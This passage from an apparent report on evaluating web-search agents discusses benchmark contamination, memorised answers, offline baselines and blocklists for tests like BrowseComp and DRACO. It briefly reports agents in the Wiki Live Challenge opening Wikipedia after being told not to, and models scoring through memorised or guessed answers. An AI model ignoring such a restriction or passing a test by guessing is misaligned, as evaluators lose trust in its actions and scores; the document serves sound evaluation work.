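With tools, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, probably mostly because they couldn't answer the new questions from memory. The new questions don't seem inherently harder, since human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Leaked BrowseComp answers are unlikely to explain most of the drop, because they added at most 5.1 points to the scores of the five unfiltered agents that Pang and colleagues tested.

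The new questions also changed the ranking. Among the seven open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp with 51.4%, and GLM 5.1 came first with 68.0%. On *LiveBrowseComp*, DeepSeek v3.2 moved up to second with 37.6%, ahead of GLM 5.1 with 33.9%.

This protection doesn't last. The questions are on Hugging Face, so an unfiltered agent could look for them there, and later models may learn the underlying facts in training. Anyone who runs the test now needs a blocklist for it. Keeping new questions private can delay the leaks, but then other people can't check the test.

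### Answers the model already knows

Web filters cannot remove what a model remembers from training, and this memory may matter more than leaks. Leaks typically add only a few points to a BrowseComp score, while GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions offline. A model that remembers a likely answer can use the web just to confirm it. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, more than half of the agents' queries used information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result.

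High offline scores may reflect training on the benchmark as well as broad knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that o3 and GPT-5 answered 20% and 26% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without retrieval, while every other model they tested scored below 8%. They suggest that o3 and GPT-5 may have been trained on BrowseComp.

A model can also predict an answer it has never seen. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its knowledge cutoff. The model labeled 85% of the findings as unknown. Yet for papers that reported an effect, it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance 83% of the time. For papers that found no effect, it was correct only 16% of the time, because it usually predicted an effect. A benchmark made up mostly of positive findings would therefore reward an agent for guessing that the effect exists.

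To check how often models could pass without real analysis, Li and colleagues ran every BioStudyBench task with and without data and tools. The eight models passed 24% to 51% of tasks without them and 56% to 95% with them. Evaluators of search agents can make the same comparison by first running each question offline.

Evaluators can report a separate score for the questions the model couldn't answer offline. Suppose a model answers 354 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions offline (28%) and 1,076 with web access (85%), including all of those 354. On the remaining 912 questions, it gets 722 right, or 79%, which is a better measure of what searching adds. To compare two models this way, evaluators have to remove the questions that either model answered offline, so that both scores cover the same questions.

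### Choosing a control

For public question sets such as BrowseComp, a sensible start is a narrow blocklist, a text rule, transcript review and an offline run to measure how many questions the model can answer without searching. A fixed document collection is better for a close comparison between two agents, since both search the same documents. Evaluators need new questions to measure how well an agent searches the web today, and even a small private set is a useful check on the public score. They can turn off web access to test only knowledge or reasoning, as with the original Humanity's Last Exam.

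If the questions come from one source paper and the agent is supposed to reproduce its findings, the tools have to block that paper. Telling the agent not to open it isn't enough. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which agents writing encyclopedia articles were told not to use Wikipedia, but some opened it anyway. A specialised search service doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues point out that the risk depends on how much the material an agent can search overlaps with the material used to write the test, so a search limited to medical papers can still reveal the answers to questions written from those papers.

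Zhao and colleagues took one set of questions from research papers and discarded every version of the source paper and of the papers known to contain the solution, along with any search result that quoted the problem. This is a good model for other tests based on single papers. If the source is recent, limiting results by date and re-checking those dates can also remove many later papers that repeat its findings. When there are only a few tasks, a person can screen the remaining pages.

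The safest forecasting questions are about events that haven't happened yet, because no page can contain the outcome, but the evaluator may have to wait months for a score. For past events, El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of web pages saved before the cutoff, although they didn't test this. If the agent has to search the live web, a search engine's date filter isn't enough, so the evaluator should also check the text of every result and audit a sample of what gets through. The cutoff can't be earlier than the end of the model's training data, or the training data may include the outcome. Ma and colleagues excluded any question that failed this condition for a given model.

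A wide blocklist is likely to do the most harm in general research tests such as DRACO, because useful evidence could be almost anywhere. Keeping live web access and blocking only the rubrics, the reference reports and pages about the test is better. If the test is as small as DRACO, reviewers can check every page the filter withheld instead of a sample. If the rubrics have spread to many sites, writing new tasks is probably a better use of time than adding more blocking patterns.
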